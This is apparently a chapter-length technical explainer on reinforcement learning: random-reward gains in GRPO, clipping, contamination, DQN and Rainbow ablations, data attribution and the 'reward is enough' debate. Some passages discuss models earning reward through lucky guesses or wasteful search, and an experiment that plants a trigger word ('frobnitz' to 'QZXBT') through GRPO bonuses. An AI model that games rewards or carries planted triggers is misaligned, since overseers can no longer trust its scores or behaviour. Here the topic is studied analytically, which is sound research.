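Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping gives the updates a consistent direction even when the reward is random. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the answer, and other updates have since raised it to 0.65. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.3, above the clipping limit of 1.2. Clipping removes the upward push if the random reward gave the answer a positive advantage, but leaves the downward push if the advantage is negative, so the average push is downwards. Similarly, a token whose ratio has fallen below 0.8 gets an average push upwards.

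Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token that started at a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push the token up but never down. For a token that started at 0.01, the limit is 0.012, which it can pass. The Interconnects blog post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects this difference to Clip-Higher, an earlier remedy for models that explore too little because clipping holds unlikely tokens down.

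To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They removed it from the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the program made only one update on each batch of answers, which keeps every ratio at 1. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping but produced no reliable improvement without it. Results without clipping varied widely between runs, and some runs improved by chance. Their 2025 paper left the exact mechanism open, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation and say the gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

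In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same model, data and main settings. In their repeated runs, random rewards often improved the score without clipping and could lower it with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They also proved a bound implying that, at these settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

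The bound is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the larger part of the update has no preferred direction, so much of it cancels out over time, while a small correction that always points the same way adds up. If the larger part were independent noise, a perfectly consistent correction 17 times smaller would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. A real correction would be less consistent and take longer to catch up, but we can't rule it out as an explanation based on its size alone.

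Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly affects entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so falling entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

Random updates can raise or lower a policy's average entropy, depending on its starting probabilities. If a policy chooses one of two options 95 per cent of the time, and an update moves the log-odds of that option up or down by 1 with equal chance, the option's probability becomes about 0.98 or 0.87, and average entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.24. If the policy starts at 50 per cent, the same update lowers entropy from 0.69 to 0.58. Chen and colleagues show that, for small unclipped updates, entropy falls on average when the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and rises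 when it is above that. A language model gives many of its tokens a probability near 1, which fits the rise they observed.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under two simpler learning rules, RLOO and REBEL, but could raise or lower it considerably under PPO and GRPO. On a one-step choice problem with no language model, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while the basic policy-gradient method did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO has a bias towards likely choices. But GRPO also lowered scores, so the bias doesn't reliably help. The conflict between the two sets of clipping experiments remains unresolved.

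### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Strengthening likely tokens would be especially effective if the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6 per cent of the time and reached the correct answer 53.6 per cent of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a more recent set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly. These results are hard to explain unless many of the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

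Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, only the true reward steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They concluded that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, explained the earlier gains.

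However, the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in being long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so habits that help with competition problems may have been of little use. A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), traces the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could also have learned to solve such a question during training, so this method can't establish how much of the gain came from memory.

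The model could also have scored higher than its starting 49.4 per cent without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, considerably lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model gets without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the original experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. That is close to the gain from training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat the improvement available from a better prompt.

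### Gains on problems the model had not seen

Chen and colleagues doubted that contamination was the main cause, because a stronger model derived from Llama gained from random rewards while a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not gain as much. This comparison shows that contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect. The effect may still require contamination, since the Llama model's base and teacher also both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

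Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct. With an accurate reward, the correct answers would have a total advantage of 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4, before division by the standard deviation. With 15 correct answers, the total would be 15 × (1 − 15/16), or about 0.94. Chen and colleagues define the damage as this total minus the correct answers' total advantage under random rewards, and prove that it averages 4 in the first case and about 0.94 in the second.

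On average, the damage therefore cancels the accurate signal entirely in both cases. This explains why strong models have steadier scores, since their random updates have less to disturb, but it doesn't explain why those scores would rise.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cause lies in the model being trained. They used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training on general text and the other from shortly after it had started on a more selective mixture that included task-focused data. Each version generated a set of answers. The researchers gave the answers fixed random rewards and trained both versions on both sets. The table shows accuracy after 500 updates, with 16 runs per row.

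| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more in both pairs of rows. The answers and rewards were identical within each pair, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference. But the later version's 80 per cent run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of that group's average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The last row is better evidence, because its average gain remains above 11 points without the best run.

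In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never went above 23 per cent. The random questions had no answers to learn, so the improvement must have come from more general behaviour that the instruction prompted, such as working in steps and stating a final answer in the right form.

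Models also improved on synthetic problems, where memorised answers cannot explain the gains. Contamination is therefore not the only cause, though it may account for much of the original result on MATH-500. Consistent with this, *Mirage or Method?* proposes that such surprising results depend on how well the base model can already do the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. A model that sometimes solves a problem has useful behaviour that training can strengthen, even if its usual score is low.

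### Correct answers reached by guessing

The true reward can also strengthen behaviour that has little to do with solving the problem. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, consider answers that are correct by luck. If a group has n⁺ correct answers and n⁻ wrong ones, GRPO's advantages simplify to

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{n^+}{n^-}}$$

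For one correct answer in four, this gives √3, or 1.73, as before. For one in 16, it gives √15, or 3.87. Rare successes therefore get large updates, which is useful when the model has found a way to solve a hard problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a success may only mean that the model guessed correctly.

Suppose a model answering questions with four options reasons its way to the right one 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. Guessing adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the model is right 40 per cent of the time, and half of its correct answers are guesses. GRPO gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correctly reasoned answer in the same group. Wang and colleagues call the part of the training signal that comes from guessing the spurious advantage. Search agents can have a similar problem, because a wasteful sequence of searches earns full reward if it ends in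 the right answer.

They also warn that 56 per cent of the problems in a common mathematics training set have answers from a limited range. But that range is often wide, and by their estimates of the chance of guessing each type of answer, a random guess would be right on only about 1.5 per cent of the whole set. A model can guess better than at random, but guessing is probably a much smaller problem on this set than on multiple-choice questions.

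The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage, however rare correct answers are, and scales the penalties for wrong answers to balance the total. With a model of half a billion parameters, it raised the average score on four tests with multiple-choice or otherwise limited answers from 38.5 to 43.1 per cent compared with GRPO, but made almost no difference on four tests with open answers. Some of these gains rest on few problems, and DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, did nearly as well over all eight tests. SignBalance prevents rare successes from getting extra weight, but it still cannot distinguish a guess from a solution within a group.

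### Training on stale samples

Answers written by an earlier version of the model are called stale. Large training systems often generate answers on some machines and update the model on others, so that neither process has to wait. The model may therefore change several times before an answer is used for training. As with a replay buffer, training then uses data from older policies, though these are usually much more recent than the policies that produced the data in DQN's buffer.

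GRPO's ratio only partly corrects for this. It compares the old and new probabilities of each token, but leaves out the change in probability of the tokens before it. Small differences compound over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1 per cent more likely, the whole answer is about 2.7 times as likely (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰), yet no single ratio comes near the limit of 1.2.

Even a new answer can behave like a stale one if the program that writes answers and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists this mismatch among the practical causes of failed runs. According to Verma, GSPO, a variant that uses a single ratio for the whole answer, prevents a kind of collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token.

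Stale samples matter to the dispute over random rewards because clipping does nothing when every ratio is 1. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, random rewards should have a stronger effect when a system trains on staler samples, up to a point. Two laboratories could then get different results from the same model and reward because one updates more often on each batch.

### What a random-reward control can establish

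The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include spurious rewards as a control when they report gains from reinforcement learning. A random-reward run uses the same model, problems, prompts and learning rule as the true-reward run, but removes only the information about which answers are correct. If both runs improve equally, the researchers have no grounds for crediting their gain to that information. If scores stay flat across many random-reward runs but rise with the true reward, the information mattered.

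The true reward can teach a model format as well as mathematics, because an answer in the wrong format usually fails the check. Training with a format-only reward can test for this. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for the true reward. A random-reward control still needs a good prompt for measuring the starting score and a test the model has not seen, because a low baseline or leaked problems can inflate the gains from both the random and the true reward.

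Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with the true reward and 21.4 with a random one. With enough runs, the 7.7-point difference estimates how much better the model scores with accurate rewards than with random ones. It doesn't show that the other 21.4 points in the true-reward run came about in the same way as in the random one. Shao and colleagues found that under the true reward, the model at first used more code, then gradually less as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Under random rewards, it kept relying on code. The true reward therefore changed how the model solved problems more than the 7.7-point difference suggests.

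## How can one tell which component produced a behaviour?

A component of a training program produced a behaviour if the agent would have behaved differently had its designers trained it without that component. Let m be a measurement of the trained agent, such as its score or how often it does some particular thing. The effect of component c on m is then

$$\text{effect}(c) = \mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{trained with } c] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{trained without } c]$$

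An ablation estimates a component's effect by training agents with and without it and comparing their average behaviour over random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and chance events. Deleting the component from a trained agent can miss this effect, because some components are used only in training. A trained DQN agent, for example, plays exactly as before without its replay buffer and target network.

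"Without c" is often ambiguous. A designer who removes the reward can replace it with zeros, coin tosses or a different reward, and each gives a different comparison. The designer must also decide whether to retune the other settings. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' version of PPO without clipping did well once it had its own learning rate. An ablation at the old settings shows how much the finished system relies on a component, while one with retuned settings shows whether the designers needed it at all.

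A component can also affect behaviour without affecting score. For example, the agents that chose a door by its colour and those that chose by its position earned equal reward in training. In other cases, two versions behave differently only because one has learned less. Comparing them at equal score partly addresses this, for instance by using a saved copy of the better agent from when it matched the other's final score. If the two still choose different doors, learning speed is probably not the only cause.

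It helps to choose the behaviour in advance instead of counting every disagreement between two versions of an agent. Even Ostrovski and colleagues' paired networks, which trained on identical data, preferred different actions in most states. Two versions will therefore disagree often whatever the component does, and their disagreement means little unless it exceeds that between two runs of the same version.

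### DQN with and without two of its parts

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on five Atari games with every combination of replay buffer and target network. These agents played 10 million frames, a fifth as many as in the main experiment, and the researchers tried three learning rates for each combination. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, and Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduce the scores in rounded form:

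| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

In Seaquest, replay and a target network together raise the score by 2,618 points, from 276 to 2,894. Adding replay to the version with neither component raises the score by 547 points, to 823. Removing replay from the full system lowers it by 1,891 points, to 1,003. The measured effect of replay is therefore larger when the agent also has a target network.

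Neither removing components one at a time nor adding them one at a time correctly divides the gain of 2,618 points between replay and the target network. Removing replay from the full system lowers the score by 1,891 points and removing the target network lowers it by 2,071, which adds up to 151 per cent of the gain. Adding replay to the bare system raises the score by 547 points and adding the target network raises it by 727, which adds up to 49 per cent. The rest of the gain appears only when both are present, so it doesn't belong to either one.

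The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. With two components there are two orders, so the value for replay is

$$\phi_{\text{replay}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{replay}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{target})\big]$$

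where v is the score of each version. For Seaquest this is (547 + 1,891)/2 = 1,219. The table gives the results for all five games:

| Game | Replay: added first | Replay: removed first | Replay: average | Target: added first | Target: removed first | Target: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 238 | 307 | 272.5 | 7 | 76 | 41.5 |
| Enduro | 802 | 864 | 833 | 113 | 175 | 144 |
| River Raid | 2,650 | 4,579 | 3,614.5 | 1,415 | 3,344 | 2,379.5 |
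| Seaquest | 547 | 1,891 | 1,219 | 727 | 2,071 | 1,399 |
| Space Invaders | 524 | 716 | 620 | 71 | 263 | 167 |

The two averages for each game add up to the whole gain, which makes the Shapley value convenient for dividing the gain between components. But the average can't replace the removal figure for an engineer deciding whether to drop replay from a working system, or the addition figure for one who can add only one component to a bare system. The choice of method hardly matters in Enduro, where replay's share of the gain is 82 per cent by one method and 88 per cent by the other, but in Seaquest its share is 21 or 72 per cent, depending on the method.

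How strongly the components appear to interact also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. In Seaquest, replay adds far more points when there is a target network, but it multiplies the score by nearly the same factor without one (about 3.0) as with one (about 2.9). In Breakout, replay also adds more points with a target network, but the factor falls from about 80 to about 32.

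The scores are rough. Each agent had 40 evaluations during training, and the paper reports the highest average score. The best of 40 noisy averages tends to be too high, for the same reason that the max in Q-learning overestimates values. The table gives one number per combination and doesn't show how much runs varied. The standard settings came from an informal search on five games, three of which are in this table. If that search used the full system, the settings probably favour it.

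### Counting reward as a component

The same arithmetic can include the reward. Suppose that, without any informative reward, an agent would score 0 in Seaquest whichever other components it had. (This is a simplification, since even random play can earn points.) If we remove the reward from the full system, it gets credit for all 2,894 points. If we add it first, to a program with neither replay nor a target network, it gets 276. Averaged over the six orders in which the three components could be added, it gets

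$$\tfrac13(276) + \tfrac16(823) + \tfrac16(1{,}003) + \tfrac13(2{,}894) = 1{,}361$$

So the reward's share of the score is 100 per cent, about 10 per cent or 47 per cent, depending on the comparison. People who say that the agent plays well because of its reward usually have in mind the 100 per cent figure, which comes from removing the reward. That figure is correct, but the other components also contribute, because removing replay and the target network together would lower the score by 90 per cent.

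### The same test on smaller tasks

In *Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, an undated blog post, Dudev, Hussain and colleagues repeated the four-way test on three small control tasks, with 25 seeds and a network with a single hidden layer. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the version with both components did best. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, replay alone earned the highest average return. Adding a target network lowered the return with or without replay, so the target network's Shapley value there is negative.

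The result is different for the size of the value estimates. In all three tasks, the estimates exceeded any possible return (the soft divergence described earlier) in every run with neither component and in no run with a target network. Target networks kept the estimates realistic, while replay did more to improve the policy. Dudev and colleagues chose their settings by hand for the version with neither component and kept them for the others, so any bias from tuning probably favours that version, unlike in a system tuned as a whole.

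### Taking Rainbow apart

With more than two components, researchers rarely train every combination. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six extensions of DQN, then removed them one at a time, testing the resulting agents on 57 Atari games. Earlier sections covered four of the extensions: double Q-learning, prioritised replay, multi-step returns and predicting the distribution of returns. The fifth, a dueling network, estimates the value of a state and the relative merit of each action separately, then combines them. The sixth, a noisy network, has adjustable random noise in its weights, which makes the agent explore without a fixed rate of random actions.

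The paper also lists median scores for earlier agents, as a percentage of a human expert's score. These allow a rough comparison between adding a component to a simpler agent and removing it from Rainbow, which itself scored 223 per cent:

| Component | Median score when added to a simpler agent | Effect on the median of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | From 79% to 117% | Little change |
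| Dueling network | From 117% to 151% | No significant change |
| Prioritised replay | From 117% to 140% | Large drop |
| Distribution of returns | From 79% to 164% | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
| Noisy network | From 79% to 118% | Drop, with gains in some games |
| Multi-step returns | No comparable figure | Large drop |

The middle column combines results from several publications with different settings, so the gains are only approximate. Still, the dueling network seems to have helped a simpler agent more than prioritised replay did, while in Rainbow prioritised replay mattered far more. The full system beat the version without prioritised replay in 53 of 57 games, and the version without multi-step returns also in 53.

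Hessel and colleagues suggest that double Q-learning made so little difference because Rainbow's value estimates were limited to the range from −10 to 10. Actual returns were often above 10, so the agent underestimated returns instead of overestimating them. The limited range may already have prevented the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to reduce. When either of two components is enough, removing one at a time has no effect, so both look useless even if removing both would badly hurt performance.

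A median score can also hide the effect of a component that helps in some games and hurts in others. Removing the dueling network changed the median little, but the effect differed between games. The network perhaps helped in games where the agent was already well above human level and did some harm where it was below.

A full Shapley calculation for six components needs results for all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Hessel and colleagues report about 10 days per run on one graphics processor, so running each combination once on each of the 57 games would have taken 64 × 57 × 10 days, or about 100 years of processor time. Removing components one at a time took roughly a ninth of that. Hessel and colleagues did limited manual tuning and used one learning rate for all versions of Rainbow, so some of the drops in score may reflect settings that suited the full system better.

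Later experiments with Rainbow often use a reduced version. The one Fedus and colleagues studied leaves out double Q-learning, dueling networks and noisy networks. In their tests of buffer capacity, described earlier, multi-step returns were decisive both when added to DQN and when removed from Rainbow. Agreement between adding and removing a component is better evidence than a large effect in only one of those tests, because the result is less likely to depend on the rest of the system.

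No ablation can test a component that nobody has thought to remove. Policy churn, for example, helped DQN explore long before anyone measured it.

### How many runs are enough

Two training runs of the same program can differ more than runs of different programs do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

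Language models show the same problem. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to reward a small model for answering prompts that contained the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". In three runs that differed only in their seeds, the trained models did this on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts. The standard deviation is 30 percentage points. With a spread that large, a researcher would need about 16 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points at the usual 5 per cent threshold. (Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, so this is an order of magnitude.)

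Reporting standards have improved since 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range of uncertainty with every average, and averaging only the middle half of results so that a few extreme runs cannot dominate. Neither practice corrects for uneven tuning. If a designer tunes the full system for a month and the ablated one for an afternoon, the comparison is unfair, and running more seeds makes the result more precise without making it fairer.

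### Changing the reward and retraining

A researcher can test whether a particular reward produced a behaviour by changing only that reward and training again. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that learned to hunt ghosts differed from the agent with clipped rewards in both its rewards and its normalisation, so comparing the two cannot show which change produced the hunting. A third agent, with normalisation and clipped rewards, would separate the two changes. Random-reward controls work on a similar principle.

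Nautiyal planted a behaviour so that its cause would be known. The program gave a bonus for some of the answers that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, removing the answers that had received the bonus and retraining lowered the behaviour's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. The bonus therefore increased the behaviour.

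The bonus was only one cause of the behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also trained on ten examples of the correct response, which it needed to get started. In the first seed, it still gave the response on about 65 per cent of test prompts after the boosted answers were gone. Someone who found the bonus in the code might have attributed the whole behaviour to it, when removing the bonus would have eliminated about a third.

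### Tracing a decision to training experience

Retraining without each experience in turn would be far too expensive, since an agent may have millions of them. Data attribution methods estimate the result from gradients instead. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, apply the idea to PPO. To ask why an agent takes action a in state s, they calculate the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more probable. An experience gets a positive score if its own update pushed the weights in a similar direction:

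$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_j)$$

Here L_i is the part of PPO's objective that comes from experience i, and the sum runs over the updates that used it. If the desired direction is (1, 2), an experience that pushes towards (3, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5, and one that pushes towards (2, −2) scores 2 − 4 = −2.

One study traced how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential experiences were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, they came mostly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. By the end, the influence scores were near zero and mostly noise. Explaining the habit by the agent's training would therefore involve different experiences at different stages.

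Hu and colleagues also scored experiences by their effect on return. The most harmful ones tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a poor action that the critic had rated as better than average. Filtering out harmful experiences let agents match ordinary PPO's performance in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds of training, while discarding experiences at random made training worse. So the scores contain useful information, but they cover only one round. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores don't clearly correspond to what would have happened without the experience.

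This question is difficult partly because it has two readings. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), two counterfactuals that coincide for a fixed dataset differ when a learner shapes its own future data. Suppose an agent in the corridor first reaches the ten coins through a lucky series of random steps, then returns a hundred times. If we delete the first visit and keep the later data as recorded, the agent still learns to go right, but if we let it gather its data again after the deletion, it may never find the coins.

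*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the second reading, defining an experience's influence as the change in the final policy when training continues without it, including the effect of changes in the data gathered later. In Lunar Lander, some experiences that steadied the craft looked harmful over a single round but proved beneficial over many. The method estimates these long-term effects by following a small change in the weights through later updates.

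Liu, Tang and colleagues then checked the method's estimates by removing groups of experiences and retraining. On two simulated robots, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method. Even the higher correlations leave most of the ranking unexplained, and the check covered only two rounds of training. They also found that allowing for changes in later data barely improved the estimates, though such changes have little time to build up in two rounds.

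An attribution method can score well without identifying what taught a behaviour. In Nautiyal's experiment, ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, identified the planted answers at more than four times the rate of chance. This matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three seeds. GRPO needs unequal rewards within a group to learn, and the bonus made them unequal. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the bonus was active, but did not show which answers within those steps had taught the behaviour.

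Results for single answers changed between seeds and even between two sets of answers from the same model. In all three seeds, however, the gradient from the nonsense word itself pointed in the expected direction, provided that the researcher measured the target direction in a realistic context. The evidence comes from a single preprint on one small model with an artificial behaviour, but its controls would be easy to add to other attribution studies.

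### Looking inside the network

A researcher can also look for the cause of a decision in the trained network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with.

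In one study, researchers first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for concepts that an agent would need for planning. They then traced how plans formed inside the network. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, they also altered the plans, which changed the agent's behaviour. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. Its plans emerged in training when it also began to benefit from extra computation before acting.

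The plans found in the agent explain its moves better than its reward or its list of components could, since no part of the program was labelled as planning. But they don't explain why training produced a planner. Attributing the planning to the reward, the network's design or the choice of levels would require changing each of these, retraining, and looking for plans again.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the reward

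All these methods require access to the training program, its data or the network. An outsider who can only watch the agent may be unable to infer its reward, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent in the corridor always steps left from square 1 and takes the single coin. Its designer may have set γ as low as 0.3, the agent may never have found the right-hand exit, or the reward in training may have been different, with the larger prize on the left.

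More observation can rule out some of these. If we start the agent on square 2 and γ is 0.3, the right-hand exit is worth 3 and the left-hand one 0.3, so a well-trained agent will turn right. In general, though, no amount of observation is enough. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explained why in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy:

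$$\pi = p(R)$$

Observing an agent reveals only its policy, π. If π maximises a reward R, it could come from an agent that maximises R, one that minimises −R, or one that ignores reward and follows π. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every state, so observing more behaviour cannot show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one that fits. A minimiser of −R behaves the same way as a maximiser of R, and turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs. An observer therefore has to assume something about the planner, for example that the agent is trying to do well and makes certain kinds of mistake.

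An observer who assumes that an agent maximises reward perfectly still cannot identify the reward uniquely, because multiplying rewards by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The assumption is also often false of deep reinforcement learning agents. Their "planner" includes the replay buffer, the target network, the discount factor and the point at which training stopped, so the observer will attribute the effects of these to the reward.

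Developers can tell which component produced a behaviour more easily than outside observers can, because they can read the reward in the code and change it. They therefore know what the reward in training was, but they need separate tests to find out whether the trained agent represents reward and aims at it.

### A procedure

Someone who wants to know which component produced a behaviour could proceed as follows:

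1. Choose the behaviour and how to measure it before training anything, and record the score separately.
2. Write down what will replace the component, and whether the versions will have equal amounts of play, equal numbers of updates or both. Tune each version with the same effort.
3. Remove the component from the full system and add it to a simple one. If two components might overlap, train all four combinations.
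4. Run a few seeds to see how much results vary, then work out how many are needed. Report every run, including those that failed.
5. If the versions differ in score, compare their behaviour again at equal score.
6. If the suspected cause is the reward, change only the reward and retrain. Include a run with random rewards.
7. Use data attribution and probes to find candidate causes. Confirm them by retraining without the experiences in question, or by altering the network's internal activity and watching what the agent does.
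8. If adding and removing the component give different answers, report both, along with the system in which each was measured.

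## Does the need for extra components count against the claim that reward is enough?

*Reward is enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment. This hypothesis has several parts, and most of the components that working systems need besides reward, such as replay buffers and target networks, bear on only one of them.

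### What the hypothesis covers

Wang separates the claim into parts in the review slides *Reward is Enough*. One part is that we can understand an ability by seeing how it helps an agent obtain reward. Another is that reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. The boldest is that agents learning by trial and error to maximise reward could acquire most of these abilities, so powerful reinforcement learning might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

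"Reward is enough" does not specify a learning algorithm. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world. Sutton replied that it couldn't, because it was about the problem, not methods for solving it. In his view, reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the creation of a model.

In the corridor, an agent that always does the same thing on a given square has only eight possible policies, so a program could try them all and keep the best without a replay buffer, target network or Q-function. With 100 situations and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ policies, and trying a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Reward still determines which policy is best, but finding that policy now depends on the learning method.

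The environment matters too. An agent could not learn a language by collecting coins in the corridor, because speaking would not earn it any more of them. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides on the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. The slides describe the natural world as rich enough for the hypothesis to hold, but say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not. They present maximising reward efficiently as a remaining challenge for researchers.

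On this reading, needing a target network is no more evidence against the hypothesis that reward is enough than needing a computer is, because both are means of finding a policy that earns more reward.

### Knowledge from the designers

Some components supply knowledge as well as improving learning. Roitblat makes this objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, using the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules, a way to search possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs move probabilities. AlphaZero therefore never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. Roitblat doubts that AlphaZero in this form could learn even Monopoly.

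He argues more generally that reward selects among behaviours but doesn't create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply the possible actions and often decide how the agent represents its situation.

The objection is stronger against some components than others. A target network adds no information about the task beyond what the agent's own experience provides, and an auxiliary task that predicts the next screen mostly extracts more from data the agent already has. By contrast, a system given the rules of chess has knowledge that did not come from its experience. If a system succeeds only when its designers supply such knowledge, its success does not show that reward and interaction would have been enough.

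Later systems have met part of this objection. MuZero, for instance, plans with a model that it learned. But it is hard to separate what is built in from what is learned, because even a network's architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Most of its data therefore came from its own experience, but that doesn't show whether it could have started without the human proofs.

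### Several aims and a single number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need a reward made up of a list of numbers, one for each aim, rather than a single number (a scalar).

Silver and his co-authors had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of aims. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the three policies earn

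$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third policy. But a designer who cares most about whichever aim the robot serves worse would want that policy.

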